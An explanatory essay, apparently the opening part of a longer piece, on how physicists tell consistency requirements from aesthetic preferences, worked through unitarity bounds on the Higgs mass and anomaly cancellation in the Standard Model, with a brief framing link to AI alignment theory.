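# Mathematical consistency and beauty as guides in theoretical physics, and what counts as a binding constraint in AI alignment theory

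## What physicists mean by consistency and by beauty, and how to tell them apart

Theoretical physicists often have to choose among theories long before an experiment can decide between them. One guide is mathematical consistency. The probabilities of all possible outcomes of a collision must add up to one, so a theory in which they add up to 1.3 is wrong, whatever its other merits. The other guide is a preference for theories that are simple, elegant or free of odd-looking numbers, which physicists tend to call beauty. Whether the two guides differ in kind became a pressing question after the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012 but then found none of the other new particles that arguments from beauty had led many theorists to expect.

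A similar question arises in AI alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual work on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of this work concerns systems more capable than any researchers can yet experiment on, so theorists rely on arguments that a capable system must have some property, or that no system could have a certain combination of properties. Such an argument may rest on a real contradiction or on a preference about what a rational agent should look like, and there are few experiments to show when someone has confused the two.

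### The physics in brief

Quantum mechanics describes matter at the scale of atoms, and special relativity describes anything that moves at close to the speed of light. Their original forms conflict. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, does not keep the same form for observers in relative motion, as relativity requires, and it cannot describe collisions in which some particles vanish and others appear. Physicists developed quantum field theory to deal with both problems. Its basic objects are fields, which are quantities spread over all of space and time. Particles are excitations of those fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Field Theory* treats it as more a framework than a finished theory, because a physicist gets a particular quantum field theory by choosing which fields exist and how they interact.

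Physicists test such a theory mainly by colliding particles. For each possible outcome they calculate a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the probability of that outcome. Almost no realistic theory can be solved exactly, so they calculate the amplitude as a series of corrections. The leading terms largely reproduce classical physics, and the quantum effects typically come from later terms, called loops.

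A gauge symmetry is a freedom to change the quantities in the equations, by a different amount at each point of space and time, without changing anything observable. In electromagnetism, the standard example, physicists compute the electric and magnetic fields from two potentials, φ and A. For any function χ of space and time, replacing A by A − ∇χ and φ by φ + ∂χ/∂t leaves both fields unchanged, because the extra terms cancel. This is why Quevedo and Schachner (2024), in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*, call gauge invariance a redundancy in the description. Yet if a theorist starts with an electron that interacts with nothing and requires this freedom, the equations need extra terms, and those terms turn out to be the electromagnetic field. The full set of such transformations is the theory's gauge group, and it determines which force-carrying particles the theory contains.

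The Standard Model is the quantum field theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. CERN's introduction *The Standard Model* lists six quarks, six leptons (the electron and its relatives), the carriers of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, and the Higgs boson. The model's gauge group is SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), where SU(3) describes the strong force and SU(2) × U(1) describes the electromagnetic and weak forces together. The model agrees with thousands of measurements at energies up to about 1 TeV, roughly a thousand times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.

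### Unitarity, renormalizability, anomalies and naturalness

Unitarity is the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes of a process sum to one. *Lectures on perturbative unitarity and decoupling in Higgs physics* (Logan, 2022) uses it to derive a limit on scattering amplitudes, since no more probability can flow out of a collision than flowed in. If an approximate calculation breaks the limit, either the theory lacks an ingredient or the omitted corrections are too large to ignore.

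Renormalizability concerns the infinities that loop corrections tend to produce. Sabine Hossenfelder (2018) points out in *Screams for Explanation* that these infinities are not observable, so physicists can subtract another suitably chosen infinity and use a measurement to fix the finite remainder. A theory is renormalizable if a finite number of measured constants is enough to absorb all the infinities. A nonrenormalizable theory may still work as an effective field theory, which physicists trust only below a stated energy.

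An anomaly occurs when quantum effects break a symmetry of the classical theory. If the symmetry is global, meaning that the same transformation applies everywhere, the anomaly is harmless, and one such anomaly explains the rate at which a particle called the neutral pion decays into two photons. But *A Pedagogical Introduction to Anomalies in Quantum Field Theory* (Çubukçu and Bilal, 2026) states that an anomaly in a gauge symmetry would eventually ruin renormalizability, unitarity or the theory's agreement with relativity, unless the contributions of the different particles cancel.

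Naturalness is the expectation that a theory's constants need no delicate, unexplained cancellation. In its general form, numbers without units, such as the ratio of two masses, should not be too far from 1. A weaker version, technical naturalness, allows a tiny number if setting it to zero would give the theory an additional symmetry. The masses of electrons and quarks pass that test, but the Higgs boson's mass does not. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), the Higgs is a hundred million billion (10¹⁷) times lighter than the highest energy scales in nature. The hierarchy problem is the question of why it is so light.

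### Hossenfelder's thesis

Unitarity and naturalness can look alike because both come with equations, and theorists have used both to argue that new particles must exist. Hossenfelder claims that their track records are very different. In the essay *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth* (Erraticus, first published in Aeon), she argues that the problems behind the great theory-led breakthroughs were mathematical contradictions, whatever the physicists involved may have felt about beauty.

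Special relativity is the clearest case. Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism contain one fixed speed of light, while in Newton's mechanics every speed depends on how the observer moves, so the two theories were inconsistent. Einstein removed the inconsistency by giving up absolute time. Special relativity then contradicted Newton's law of gravity, in which a mass pulls on distant objects instantly, and general relativity resolved that conflict. Dirac's work on the conflict between special relativity and quantum mechanics led to quantum field theory. Hossenfelder also includes the Higgs boson among these cases, because without it the calculations give probabilities above one.

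Other ideas were beautiful but had no contradiction to resolve. The essay names simplicity, naturalness and elegance as the criteria at work in them. Simplicity here means that a theory should be simple in absolute terms, which is a stronger demand than Occam's razor, the rule of taking the simpler of two theories that do the same job. Elegance, the vaguest of the three, mixes simplicity and surprise. Kepler's scheme of planetary orbits stacked in regular solids had this kind of appeal, and so did the idea that atoms are knots in an invisible ether. Among modern examples, grand unified theories merge the three forces of the Standard Model into one and imply that protons decay, but experimenters have looked for that decay since the 1980s without seeing it. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, would make the Higgs mass natural, but the LHC has found no partners. Some theories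 that contemporaries found ugly, including Kepler's ellipses, turned out to be right.

Hossenfelder defines consistency as the absence of internal contradictions in a theory's regime of applicability. The regime matters because a theory can be consistent at some energies and not at others. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive decay, for example, violates the unitarity limit at high enough energies but leads to no contradiction at low ones. A claim that a theory is inconsistent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the energy, or other condition, at which the contradiction appears. Consistency in this sense also doesn't show that a theory is true.

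Hossenfelder uses the distinction between consistency and beauty to sort the open problems of fundamental physics. She considers a problem good if a theory conflicts with data or with itself.

| Open problem | What is at issue | Good problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum gravity | General relativity and quantum field theory do not fit together at extremely short distances | Yes, though quantizing gravity may not be the only repair |
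| Dark matter | Known matter and known laws cannot account for the gravity that astronomers observe | Yes, a conflict with data |
| Measurement problem | Quantum mechanics postulates how measuring devices behave, when this should follow from the theory of their parts | Yes |
| Black hole information loss | Black holes seem to destroy information that quantum mechanics preserves | Yes in principle, but there are many possible repairs and no experiment to choose among them |
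| Hierarchy problem | The Higgs boson is very light, or equivalently gravity is very weak | No |
| Grand unification | There are three forces where many physicists would like one | No, with one numerical coincidence left undecided |
| Flatness problem | The curvature of the early universe was extremely small | No |

Calling something "not a good problem" is a judgement about where progress is likely. Hossenfelder, for example, would welcome a way to calculate the particle masses but doubts that searching for one is promising. A good problem also doesn't guarantee a good research programme, as the black hole entry shows.

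Quantum gravity and the hierarchy problem show how to tell consistency from beauty. The strong, weak and electromagnetic forces act within a given space and time, whereas general relativity identifies gravity with the curvature of space and time itself. When physicists treat gravity as one more quantum field with interactions at single points, they get infinities they cannot control near the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres. The same treatment works well as an effective theory at everyday energies, so physicists know the scale at which the conflict arises.

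The Higgs mass involves no comparable breakdown. If the Standard Model remains valid up to the energies at which theorists expect it to fail, quantum corrections to the mass are at least 13 orders of magnitude larger than the mass itself. Physicists subtract a term that almost cancels them. Nobody can measure the corrections or the subtracted term separately, and the resulting predictions agree with experiment. The only remaining complaint is a feeling that such a close cancellation is improbable, and Hossenfelder objects that no one has a probability distribution for calculating how improbable it is.

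### Why the vocabulary does not settle it

Physicists use words loosely, so their language does not reliably separate consistency from beauty. Steven Weinberg, one of the architects of the Standard Model, compared the model to a piece of music in which one would not change a note, which sounds like an aesthetic judgement. Branahl (2024), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, replies that the comparison understates how constrained the physics is, because a symphony with an altered theme is still a symphony, whereas the Standard Model's equations do not allow such changes. The sense of inevitability is a by-product of the model's internal consistency.

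Theorists have formulas for naturalness and can compute how sensitive one constant is to another. Yet *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) cites several physicists who call it an aesthetic principle or an aesthetic choice. In CERN Courier's *Understanding naturalness* (2019), the theorist Nathaniel Craig accepts that naturalness can be defined mathematically but says that what to do with the result is a matter of personal judgement. Physicists also can't resolve this by measuring beauty directly, because there are no clear parameters for a theory's elegance or simplicity, as the philosopher Richard Dawid observes in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017).

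It is safer to define consistency and beauty by what happens when a theory lacks them. A consistency requirement is one that a theory cannot violate without producing a contradiction in the domain where it applies. An aesthetic criterion is a preference among theories that are all free of contradiction. A binding constraint is a requirement that no acceptable theory in the stated domain can violate, given explicit premises that have independent support. Some philosophers doubt that consistency and beauty separate so cleanly, but these definitions at least give both sides something to test.

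### Five steps for judging a requirement

The procedure below combines points that physicists and philosophers have made separately, and only the order is new.

1. Derive the contradiction and the scale at which it appears. A theory is inconsistent, in the definition that Fu, in *Beauty Leads to Truth*, uses, if it entails some statement and also the negation of that statement. Whoever claims a consistency requirement should therefore be able to produce the pair, and to name the energy or distance at which they collide. If no one can, and no data stand against the theory either, the demand is a preference.

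2. List what the requirement excludes and what it leaves open. A contradiction shows that something has to change and seldom shows what. Quevedo and Schachner argue from relativity and quantum mechanics that elementary particles can have only five values of spin (0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 2) out of infinitely many. That is a severe restriction, and it still leaves the gauge group and the list of matter particles open.

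3. Test each premise. A derivation is only as strong as its weakest assumption. Weinberg once proposed a slightly nonlinear version of quantum mechanics, and as Fu recounts, it did not much trouble him that experiments found no sign of the effect, which might simply have been too small. What counted against the theory was that it would allow people to send signals instantaneously over large distances, contrary to special relativity. The objection has force because special relativity has a great deal of evidence of its own. Had the premise been a convenient assumption about how signals ought to behave, Weinberg could have dropped the assumption and kept the theory.

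4. Look for a hidden assumption about probability or simplicity. The astronomer Tycho Brahe rejected the idea that the Earth circles the Sun because the stars should then appear to shift over the year, and he saw no shift. The way out was to put the stars enormously far away, which Brahe thought absurd. The nearest one is in fact about 30,000 times more distant than the planets, as Butterfield (2019), in *Lost in Math?*, notes in retelling the case. Brahe's reasoning was valid. But he had no statistics on the distances of stars, and took it for granted that they would be comparable with those of the planets.

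5. Test any claim that only one theory survives. Such claims are always relative to a starting list. Branahl reads the inevitability of the Standard Model in this weak sense: once a physicist postulates the symmetry SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), the nature of the forces follows, but nothing proves that the world had to have that symmetry. So one has to ask which theories were on the list at the start, and whether contradictions removed the rest or someone left them off because they looked unpromising.

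## Deriving a contradiction: unitarity and the Higgs boson

The first step in judging a requirement is to derive the contradiction and find the energy at which it appears. Physicists have done this most thoroughly for the weak force, which causes neutrons to decay. The first derivation showed that Fermi's theory of the weak force could not hold much above 0.6 TeV. The second, completed in 1977, showed that a Higgs boson or something else new had to appear at around 1 TeV.

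### Partial waves and the limit of one half

Two particles that collide can fly off at any angle θ, and the scattering amplitude M depends on that angle. Because a collision conserves angular momentum, physicists split M into pieces of definite angular momentum J = 0, 1, 2 and so on, called partial waves:

M = 16π Σ (2J + 1) a_J P_J(cos θ)

Here P_J is a fixed function of the angle, a Legendre polynomial (P₀ = 1, P₁ = cos θ). The complex number a_J, the partial-wave amplitude, depends only on the energy and measures how strongly the J piece scatters. The J = 0 piece is the same in all directions. The formula holds when the collision energy is much larger than the particles' masses.

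The limit on a_J follows from conservation of probability. Each partial wave converges on the collision point and then spreads out again. The collision can shift the phase of the outgoing wave, and it can shrink the wave if some of the probability goes into other kinds of particles, but it cannot make the wave larger. The collision therefore multiplies the outgoing wave by a complex number S_J whose magnitude is at most 1. Logan defines a_J = (S_J − 1)/2i, which confines a_J to a disc of radius 1/2 in the complex plane, centred on i/2. The real part of a_J therefore lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and its magnitude is at most 1. These limits hold regardless of which particles collide or what force acts between them.

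### Fermi's theory fails near 600 GeV

In Fermi's theory four particles meet at a single point, and one measured constant, G_F, sets the strength of the interaction. G_F has units of one over energy squared. *A Pedagogical Review of Electroweak Symmetry Breaking Scenarios* (Bhattacharyya, 2009) explains that measurements of neutron decay give G_F^(−1/2) ≈ 300 GeV. The amplitude M has no units, so G_F must be multiplied by the square of some energy, and at high energies the only candidate is s, the square of the total collision energy. The amplitude therefore grows in proportion to s, which is why the theory fails at high energies.

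Take a muon neutrino that strikes an electron and produces a muon and an electron neutrino. Fermi's theory gives M = 4√2 G_F s, the same at all angles, so everything is in the J = 0 wave:

a₀ = G_F s / (2√2 π)

This reaches 1/2 when the collision energy √s is about 617 GeV. No accelerator of the time came near that energy, but the argument did not depend on reaching it. The physicist T. D. Lee wrote in *Physics Today* in 1972 of "irrefutable reasons" to expect major changes in Fermi's theory at very high energies.

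The electroweak theory, which describes the electromagnetic and weak forces together, fixed this problem with a new particle, the W boson. One of the colliding particles emits a W boson and the other absorbs it. This exchange multiplies Fermi's amplitude by the factor M_W²/(M_W² + Q²), where M_W is the mass of the W boson, about 80 GeV, and Q is the momentum it carries between the particles. In neutron decay Q is much smaller than M_W, so the factor is almost exactly 1, which is why Fermi's theory had worked so well. At high energies Q² grows in proportion to s at any given angle, and the amplitude levels off. Some partial waves still grow logarithmically, but they violate unitarity only at exponentially large energies.

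Experimenters at CERN later found the W boson at the mass the theory had predicted, far below the unitarity limit of 617 GeV. Such a limit gives the highest energy at which a theory can work without modification, but it may fail at a much lower energy.

### The W boson brings its own problem

A massless particle of spin 1, such as the photon, can oscillate only at right angles to its motion. A massive one can also oscillate along its direction of motion, which is called longitudinal polarization. For a W boson of energy E, the vector describing this polarization grows like E/M_W. The calculation for two longitudinal W bosons scattering into two others contains four such factors, one for each boson, so the contribution from the diagram in which all four meet at a point grows as E⁴/M_W⁴.

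Two W bosons can also scatter by exchanging a photon or a Z boson, the neutral partner of the W. These diagrams grow just as fast, and when Logan adds them to the first one the E⁴ terms cancel. The gauge symmetry is responsible, because it ties the strength of the four-boson interaction to that of the three-boson interactions. A slower growth survives:

M ≈ (s + t)/v²

At high energies, t equals −s(1 − cos θ)/2, and v is 246 GeV. In the Standard Model, v is the Higgs field's value in empty space, but physicists can calculate it from the W boson's mass and the strength of the weak force, or directly from G_F, without assuming that a Higgs boson exists.

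The energy at which this amplitude breaks the limit depends on which particles go in and come out. For a W⁺W⁻ pair scattering into another such pair, averaging over angles turns s + t into s/2. Then a₀ = s/(32πv²), which reaches 1/2 at 1.7 TeV. But W pairs can also turn into Z pairs, and quantum mechanics allows the collision to start from a mixture of the two. For the mixture that scatters most strongly, a₀ = s/(16πv²), which reaches 1/2 at 1.2 TeV. Logan gets the same 1.2 TeV with a shortcut, dropping t from the W⁺W⁻ amplitude.

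This calculation uses only W bosons, Z bosons and photons, all known before 2012. The theory of those particles and their measured interactions could not remain both complete and weakly interacting much above 1 TeV.

### Higgs exchange and the bound of Lee, Quigg and Thacker

In the Standard Model two W bosons can also exchange a Higgs boson, or merge into one that then decays. With m_h for the mass of the Higgs boson, these two diagrams add

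−(1/v²) [s²/(s − m_h²) + t²/(t − m_h²)]

At energies far above m_h, the expression in brackets approaches s + t + 2m_h². The s + t part cancels the growing amplitude from the previous step, leaving −2m_h²/v², which doesn't depend on the energy.

The cancellation requires the Higgs boson to couple to W bosons with exactly the strength the Standard Model gives. Because the cancellation depends on the square of the coupling, a coupling 10 percent weaker would leave 19 percent of the growing term, and the calculation would fail near 2.8 TeV. Several neutral Higgs bosons can produce the cancellation together, provided the squares of their couplings, in units of the Standard Model coupling, add up to one.

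The leftover term limits the mass of the Higgs boson. It gives a₀ = −m_h²/(8πv²), whose magnitude can be at most 1/2, so m_h ≤ √(4π) v, or about 870 GeV. The collision may also start from Z pairs, Higgs pairs, or any mixture of these with W pairs, so Logan arranges all the amplitudes among them in a 3 × 3 matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is 3/2 times the value for W⁺W⁻ alone, which lowers the bound to 712 GeV.

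Lee, Quigg and Thacker, who first did this calculation, gave a different critical mass, 1 TeV, in *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977). (This is Benjamin Lee, not the T. D. Lee of the *Physics Today* article.) They used the same three channels but required only that the magnitude of a₀ not exceed 1. Since the bound on m_h² is proportional to the limit on a₀, doubling the limit raises the bound on m_h by a factor of √2.

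| Channels included | Bound if a₀ is at most 1/2 | Bound if a₀ is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| W⁺W⁻ only | 870 GeV | 1.2 TeV |
| W, Z and Higgs pairs | 712 GeV | 1.0 TeV |

Published limits for more complicated models differ by the same factor. Kanemura, Kubota and Takasugi, in *Lee-Quigg-Thacker Bounds for Higgs Boson Masses in a Two-Doublet Model*, studied a theory with two sets of Higgs fields instead of one and found that at least one Higgs boson had to be lighter than 580 GeV. They note that the stricter limit would lower this figure to 410 GeV.

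In July 2012 the two large LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle. *The Higgs System in and Beyond the Standard Model* (Herrero, 2014) reports their early mass measurements as 125.5 and 125.7 GeV. The strictest bound in the table is almost six times as high. At 125 GeV, the Higgs boson's leftover contribution to the most strongly scattering mixture is about 0.015, about thirty times smaller than 1/2.

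### What a violation means

Without a Higgs boson, the leading term of the series exceeds the unitarity limit, which means that it is no longer a good approximation to the full amplitude. Logan stresses that the full amplitude of any complete theory respects the limit automatically. These results therefore don't imply that probabilities would add up to more than one, which no quantum field theory permits.

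The disc of allowed values touches the real axis only at zero, so every nonzero leading term, being real, lies outside it. For a small value such as 0.01 this is harmless, because the nearest allowed point above it has an imaginary part of about 0.0001, and the next correction in the series is the right size to supply it. For a leading term of 1/2, the only allowed point with that real part is (1 + i)/2, so the missing correction is as large as the term it corrects, and the series is useless as an approximation.

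The choice between 1/2 and 1 is partly a matter of taste because the series becomes less reliable gradually, with no sharp point where it fails. Logan prefers 1/2 for someone who wants to trust the calculation, but sees a case for 1 when deciding how large a tunnel to dig for the next collider. The spread from 700 GeV to 1 TeV comes from this choice, not from disagreement about the physics.

The contradiction therefore involves three statements that cannot all be true above roughly 1.2 TeV:

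- Probabilities add up to one.
- The W boson, the Z boson and the photon are the only particles that take part.
- Their interactions stay weak, so that the leading term is a good approximation.

Hossenfelder is therefore right that the calculations fail without a Higgs boson. But a theorist could also have kept the known particles and given up the third statement. Pions, the lightest particles that interact through the strong force, are a precedent. At low energies they scatter according to a formula of the same form, with 93 MeV (0.093 GeV) in place of 246 GeV. At higher energies their interactions become strong, and many short-lived heavier particles appear.

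### What exactly the argument predicted

Lee and colleagues concluded that either a Higgs boson lighter than about 1 TeV exists, or the weak interactions become strong at energies around 1 TeV. In the second case, they expected W and Z bosons to behave much as strongly interacting particles do at a few GeV, forming short-lived bound states and producing more W and Z bosons in bunches. They thought these strong forces could conceivably bind W and Z bosons into a particle that looked like a light Higgs boson, but they had not shown that this must happen.

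Their longer paper, *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977), calls the result a "conditional upper bound". A Higgs boson of 2 TeV would have meant that low orders of perturbation theory no longer describe the physics, which is not a contradiction. They would fail because a heavier Higgs boson interacts more strongly with itself. Its mass is given by m_h² = 2λv², where λ is the strength of the self-interaction, so a mass of 125 GeV corresponds to λ ≈ 0.13 and a mass of 1 TeV to λ ≈ 8.

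Lee, Quigg and Thacker worked within the simplest version of the electroweak theory. A different theory can satisfy the limit by adding new particles other than a Higgs boson. In Higgsless models, for example, space has a small extra dimension, and heavier versions of the W and Z bosons limit the amplitude's growth. The general prediction was therefore a Higgs boson below about 1 TeV, strong interactions among W bosons, or other new particles in the same range.

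Wells (2016), in *The theoretical physics ecosystem behind the discovery of the Higgs boson*, quotes a 1975 paper in which Ellis and colleagues apologized to experimentalists for having no idea what the Higgs boson's mass was and said they did not want to encourage big searches for it. The unitarity argument improved greatly on this by giving experimenters an energy at which a search was guaranteed to find something, a result physicists came to call a no-lose theorem. In Logan's account, the argument dictated the technical requirements of the LHC, whose designers equipped it to study strong scattering of W bosons in case no light Higgs boson turned up.

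The guarantee needed only conservation of probability, the existence of the W and Z bosons, and the way they interact with one another. The last two premises were still predictions in 1977, because nobody had yet produced a W or a Z boson. Well before anyone tested the conclusion, experimenters at the LHC's predecessor, the Large Electron Positron collider, had measured the interactions of Z bosons and photons with W bosons to about one percent, according to Bhattacharyya.

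### The case against an elementary Higgs boson

The unitarity argument allowed several alternatives, and many theorists did not choose the one that turned out to be right. Wells distinguishes the Higgs mechanism from the Higgs boson. Nearly all experts accepted the mechanism, which is the idea that some field with a nonzero value throughout space gives particles their masses. Until the boson was discovered, many were sceptical of the further claim that this field is elementary, with no smaller constituents.

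Part of the scepticism came from experience with materials. Physicists describe superconductors and magnets with fields of the same mathematical kind, and in every known case the field had turned out to describe the collective behaviour of many ordinary particles. In a superconductor, for example, it describes pairs of electrons. It seemed naive to expect the Higgs field to be the first exception. This was a reasonable generalization, but an elementary Higgs field would not have led to any contradiction.

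In 1979 Leonard Susskind called elementary fields of the Higgs type a serious flaw of the electroweak theory on grounds of naturalness, because quantum corrections make the Higgs boson's mass sensitive to physics at far higher energies. As a remedy, Susskind and Weinberg proposed technicolor, in which a new force, modelled on the strong force, binds new particles together, and the bound state takes the place of the Higgs field.

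Even without a Higgs field, the strong force would give the W boson a mass, but only about 30 MeV, compared with its actual 80 GeV. Technicolor builds on this by adding a copy of the strong force that acts at an energy about 2600 times higher, which would give the right mass. Bhattacharyya says the beauty of the theory is that it solves the hierarchy problem, because the energy at which such a force becomes strong can be far below the highest energies in nature without any delicate adjustment.

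The first difficulty was giving quarks and electrons their masses. Theorists had to enlarge the new force to do this, and the enlarged version also made quarks change type far more often than experiments allow. Suppressing those changes required raising its energy scale at least two to four orders of magnitude above the value that gives the strange quark its correct mass. Later versions eased the conflict, but precision measurements at the Large Electron Positron collider then provided further evidence against technicolor. Bhattacharyya, writing three years before the discovery of the Higgs boson, remarks that the idea was "too elegant to die" and returned in theories with extra dimensions. He also writes "nobody believes so!" in answer to whether the Standard Model's Higgs mechanism was the complete story.

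In 1997 the particle theorist Howard Georgi wrote an essay titled *Why I would be very sad if a Higgs boson were discovered*. He hoped for new strong forces, partly because physicists would learn new field theory from them, and did not think that nature "would be so malicious" as to withhold the lesson. In lectures at CERN that year, Martinus Veltman, who had shown with Gerard 't Hooft that the electroweak theory is renormalizable, also said he did not believe in the Higgs boson. Wells counts more than 1200 publications on technicolor and related alternatives, and many hundreds more on composite Higgs bosons.

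Wells also reproduces the theorist Kenneth Lane's list of objections to models with an elementary Higgs boson. Four of them are complaints about missing explanations or unlikely-looking numbers: the models do not explain why the Higgs field has a nonzero value, they need fine tuning, they have a hierarchy problem when combined with grand unification, and they give no insight into the different types of quarks and leptons. The fifth is that the models are "trivial", meaning that the Higgs boson's interaction with itself must vanish if the theory is to hold at arbitrarily high energies. By the definitions used here, that is an inconsistency, but only for someone who claims that the theory holds at all energies.

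The 2012 discovery ruled out theories with no recognizable Higgs boson, which in Wells's classification include technicolor and the Higgsless models. It did not rule out a composite Higgs boson, or an elementary one that belongs to a larger theory such as supersymmetry, though the other new particles that many advocates of those ideas expected have not appeared. The unitarity argument was right about what lay below 1 TeV, and it was never meant to establish more than that. Theorists who used naturalness to narrow the options further mostly favored the wrong ones.

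### Measuring the scattering of W bosons

Finding a particle of the right mass does not show that it cancels the growth in W scattering. To test directly whether it does, experimenters have to observe longitudinal W and Z bosons scattering off each other. The LHC collides protons, so they look for events in which a quark in each proton emits a W or Z boson, the two bosons scatter, and the quarks produce two sprays of particles close to the beam direction. These events are among the rarest the LHC experiments study, and in most of them the bosons are not longitudinal.

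The process as a whole is now well established. *Combination of vector boson scattering measurements in leptonic final states* (2026) combines seven analyses by the CMS Collaboration of data from 2016 to 2018. The measured rate for two W bosons of the same charge was 1.05 times the Standard Model's prediction, with an uncertainty of about 0.15. For two W bosons of opposite charge, it was 1.11 ± 0.20 times the prediction. The rates for WZ and ZZ pairs also agreed with the prediction. These rates include all polarizations, so the unitarity argument concerns only a small share of them.

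The ATLAS Collaboration isolated some of that part in *Evidence for longitudinally polarized W bosons* (2025). In pairs of W bosons with the same charge, the Standard Model predicts that both are longitudinal about 10 percent of the time and that exactly one is about 30 percent of the time. ATLAS selected 475 candidate events and trained neural networks to separate the polarizations by the angles and momenta of the outgoing particles. It found events with at least one longitudinal W boson at a significance of 3.3 standard deviations, compared with an expected 4.0. An earlier CMS analysis had reached 2.3. If there were no such events, chance would produce a signal as strong as the ATLAS one about once in 2000 experiments. Particle physicists call 3 standard deviations "evidence" and reserve "observation" for 5.

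ATLAS saw no significant signal for pairs in which both W bosons are longitudinal. The Standard Model predicts a rate of 0.29 ± 0.07 femtobarns, or about 40 collisions in the full data set before detector losses. ATLAS measured 0.01 ± 0.21 femtobarns, which is compatible with both the prediction and zero. It could exclude only rates above 0.45 femtobarns.

A newer ATLAS analysis, *Evidence for longitudinally polarised Z bosons in electroweak W±Z production* (2026), more than doubled the data by adding collisions from 2022 to 2024. It studied pairs of one W and one Z boson and found longitudinal Z bosons with a significance of 4.0 standard deviations. The fraction of events with a longitudinal Z boson was 0.32 ± 0.09, in agreement with the Standard Model. The analysis again set only an upper limit, 12 percent, on the fraction of events in which both bosons are longitudinal.

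So experimenters have not yet observed the process in which the cancellation has to occur, or measured it at energies where a failure to cancel would be obvious. Better evidence that the Higgs boson produces the cancellation comes from its measured couplings to W and Z bosons, which in Wells's 2016 account agreed with the Standard Model to within about 10 percent. The remaining uncertainty matters because a composite Higgs boson would cancel the growth only in part. *Vector boson scattering in composite Higgs models* (2026) calculates that the main effects would appear in longitudinal scattering at high energies, where new particles with masses of around 2 TeV could distort the distributions. According to *An optimal observable for polarization measurements* (2026), projections based on current methods have the scattering of two longitudinal bosons barely reaching the standard for an observation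 by the end of the high-luminosity LHC, the upgraded collider's planned final run.

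## Listing what a constraint excludes and what it leaves open: anomaly cancellation in the Standard Model

The unitarity argument left theorists to choose among a Higgs boson, strong forces and other new particles. Anomaly cancellation is more specific, because it requires certain sums over the charges of all quarks and leptons to equal zero, which anyone can check using arithmetic with fractions. Physicists used these sums to argue for the charm and top quarks, and the same sums nearly explain why the proton's charge is exactly opposite to the electron's. But people also credit anomaly cancellation with fixing parts of the Standard Model that it leaves free, so it is a good case for the second step in judging a requirement, listing what it excludes and what it leaves open.

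### The triangle diagram

A massless particle of spin 1/2 is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if it points the opposite way. Quantum field theory describes the two kinds with separate fields, which may carry different charges. Electromagnetism and the strong force act equally on both kinds, but W bosons interact only with left-handed quarks and leptons, and this asymmetry makes gauge anomalies possible.

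In 1969 Stephen Adler, and independently John Bell and Roman Jackiw, analysed a loop diagram in which a spin-1/2 particle travels around a triangle. Suppose there is a gauge boson at each corner. Each corner then contributes one factor of the particle's charge Q, and left-handed and right-handed particles contribute with opposite signs. For a single force of the electromagnetic type, the anomaly is proportional to

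A = Σ Q³ (left-handed) − Σ Q³ (right-handed)

If A is not zero, the quantum theory does not conserve charge. Wherever an electric field E and a magnetic field B point partly in the same direction, charge appears or disappears at a rate proportional to A E·B. But Maxwell's equations have solutions only for currents that conserve charge. A theory with a massless photon and a nonzero A is therefore inconsistent at every energy, unlike Fermi's theory, which fails only at high energies.

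Preskill (1991), in *Gauge Anomalies in an Effective Field Theory*, describes the two problems that physicists usually cite with gauge anomalies. The first concerns relativity and unitarity. Theorists can write a gauge theory in one form that clearly respects relativity and in another that clearly respects unitarity, but they need gauge symmetry to show that the two forms are equivalent. An anomaly breaks that symmetry, so they can no longer show that one theory has both properties. The second problem concerns renormalizability. The triangle diagram is finite by itself, but as Bianco, Fabbri and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Cicerone for the Physics of Charm*, it creates infinities that physicists cannot remove in the usual way when it appears in more complicated diagrams.

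Checking whether the contributions of different particles cancel is easy, because the anomaly depends on the particles' charges and not on their masses. *A Note on Gauge Anomaly Cancellation in Effective Field Theories* (2020) cites a theorem by Adler and William Bardeen, later extended to nonrenormalizable theories, that single-loop diagrams give the whole anomaly, so more complicated diagrams do not change the answer. *Anomaly cancellation condition in an effective non-perturbative electroweak theory* (2020) establishes the cancellation condition without any expansion in loops, for an electroweak theory of massless particles with a finite cutoff energy. The condition therefore involves no choice like the one between 1/2 and 1 that made the unitarity bound imprecise.

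### One family, and the gap that charm filled

Left-handed quarks and leptons come in pairs, and a W boson turns one member of a pair into the other. Physicists label the upper member with weak isospin I₃ = 1/2 and the lower with I₃ = −1/2. Right-handed particles have no such partners, so their I₃ is 0. For a triangle with two photons and the neutral boson of SU(2) at its corners, the anomaly is proportional to the sum of I₃Q² over all the left-handed particles. The lightest family gives:

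| Particle | I₃ | Charge Q | Colours | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up quark | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Down quark | −1/2 | −1/3 | 3 | −1/6 |
| Electron neutrino | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Electron | −1/2 | −1 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

Each quark counts three times because it comes in three colours, the charges of the strong force. The quarks contribute +1/2 and the leptons −1/2, so neither group is consistent without the other. By this sum, Weinberg's original electroweak model was anomalous, because he built it from leptons alone. In *The Making of the Standard Model*, he recalls doing so in 1967, when he had no faith in quarks.

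In *An Anomaly Free Version of Weinberg's Model* (1972), Claude Bouchiat, John Iliopoulos and Philippe Meyer proposed using quarks to cancel the leptons' anomaly. Weinberg found the same cancellation independently, and that year David Gross and Jackiw also published an analysis of how anomalies spoil renormalizability. At the time, the known members of the second family were the strange quark, the muon and the muon neutrino. The strange quark contributes −1/6 to the anomaly and the muon −1/2, for a total of −2/3. A fourth quark with charge 2/3 and three colours contributes +2/3, which cancels this total.

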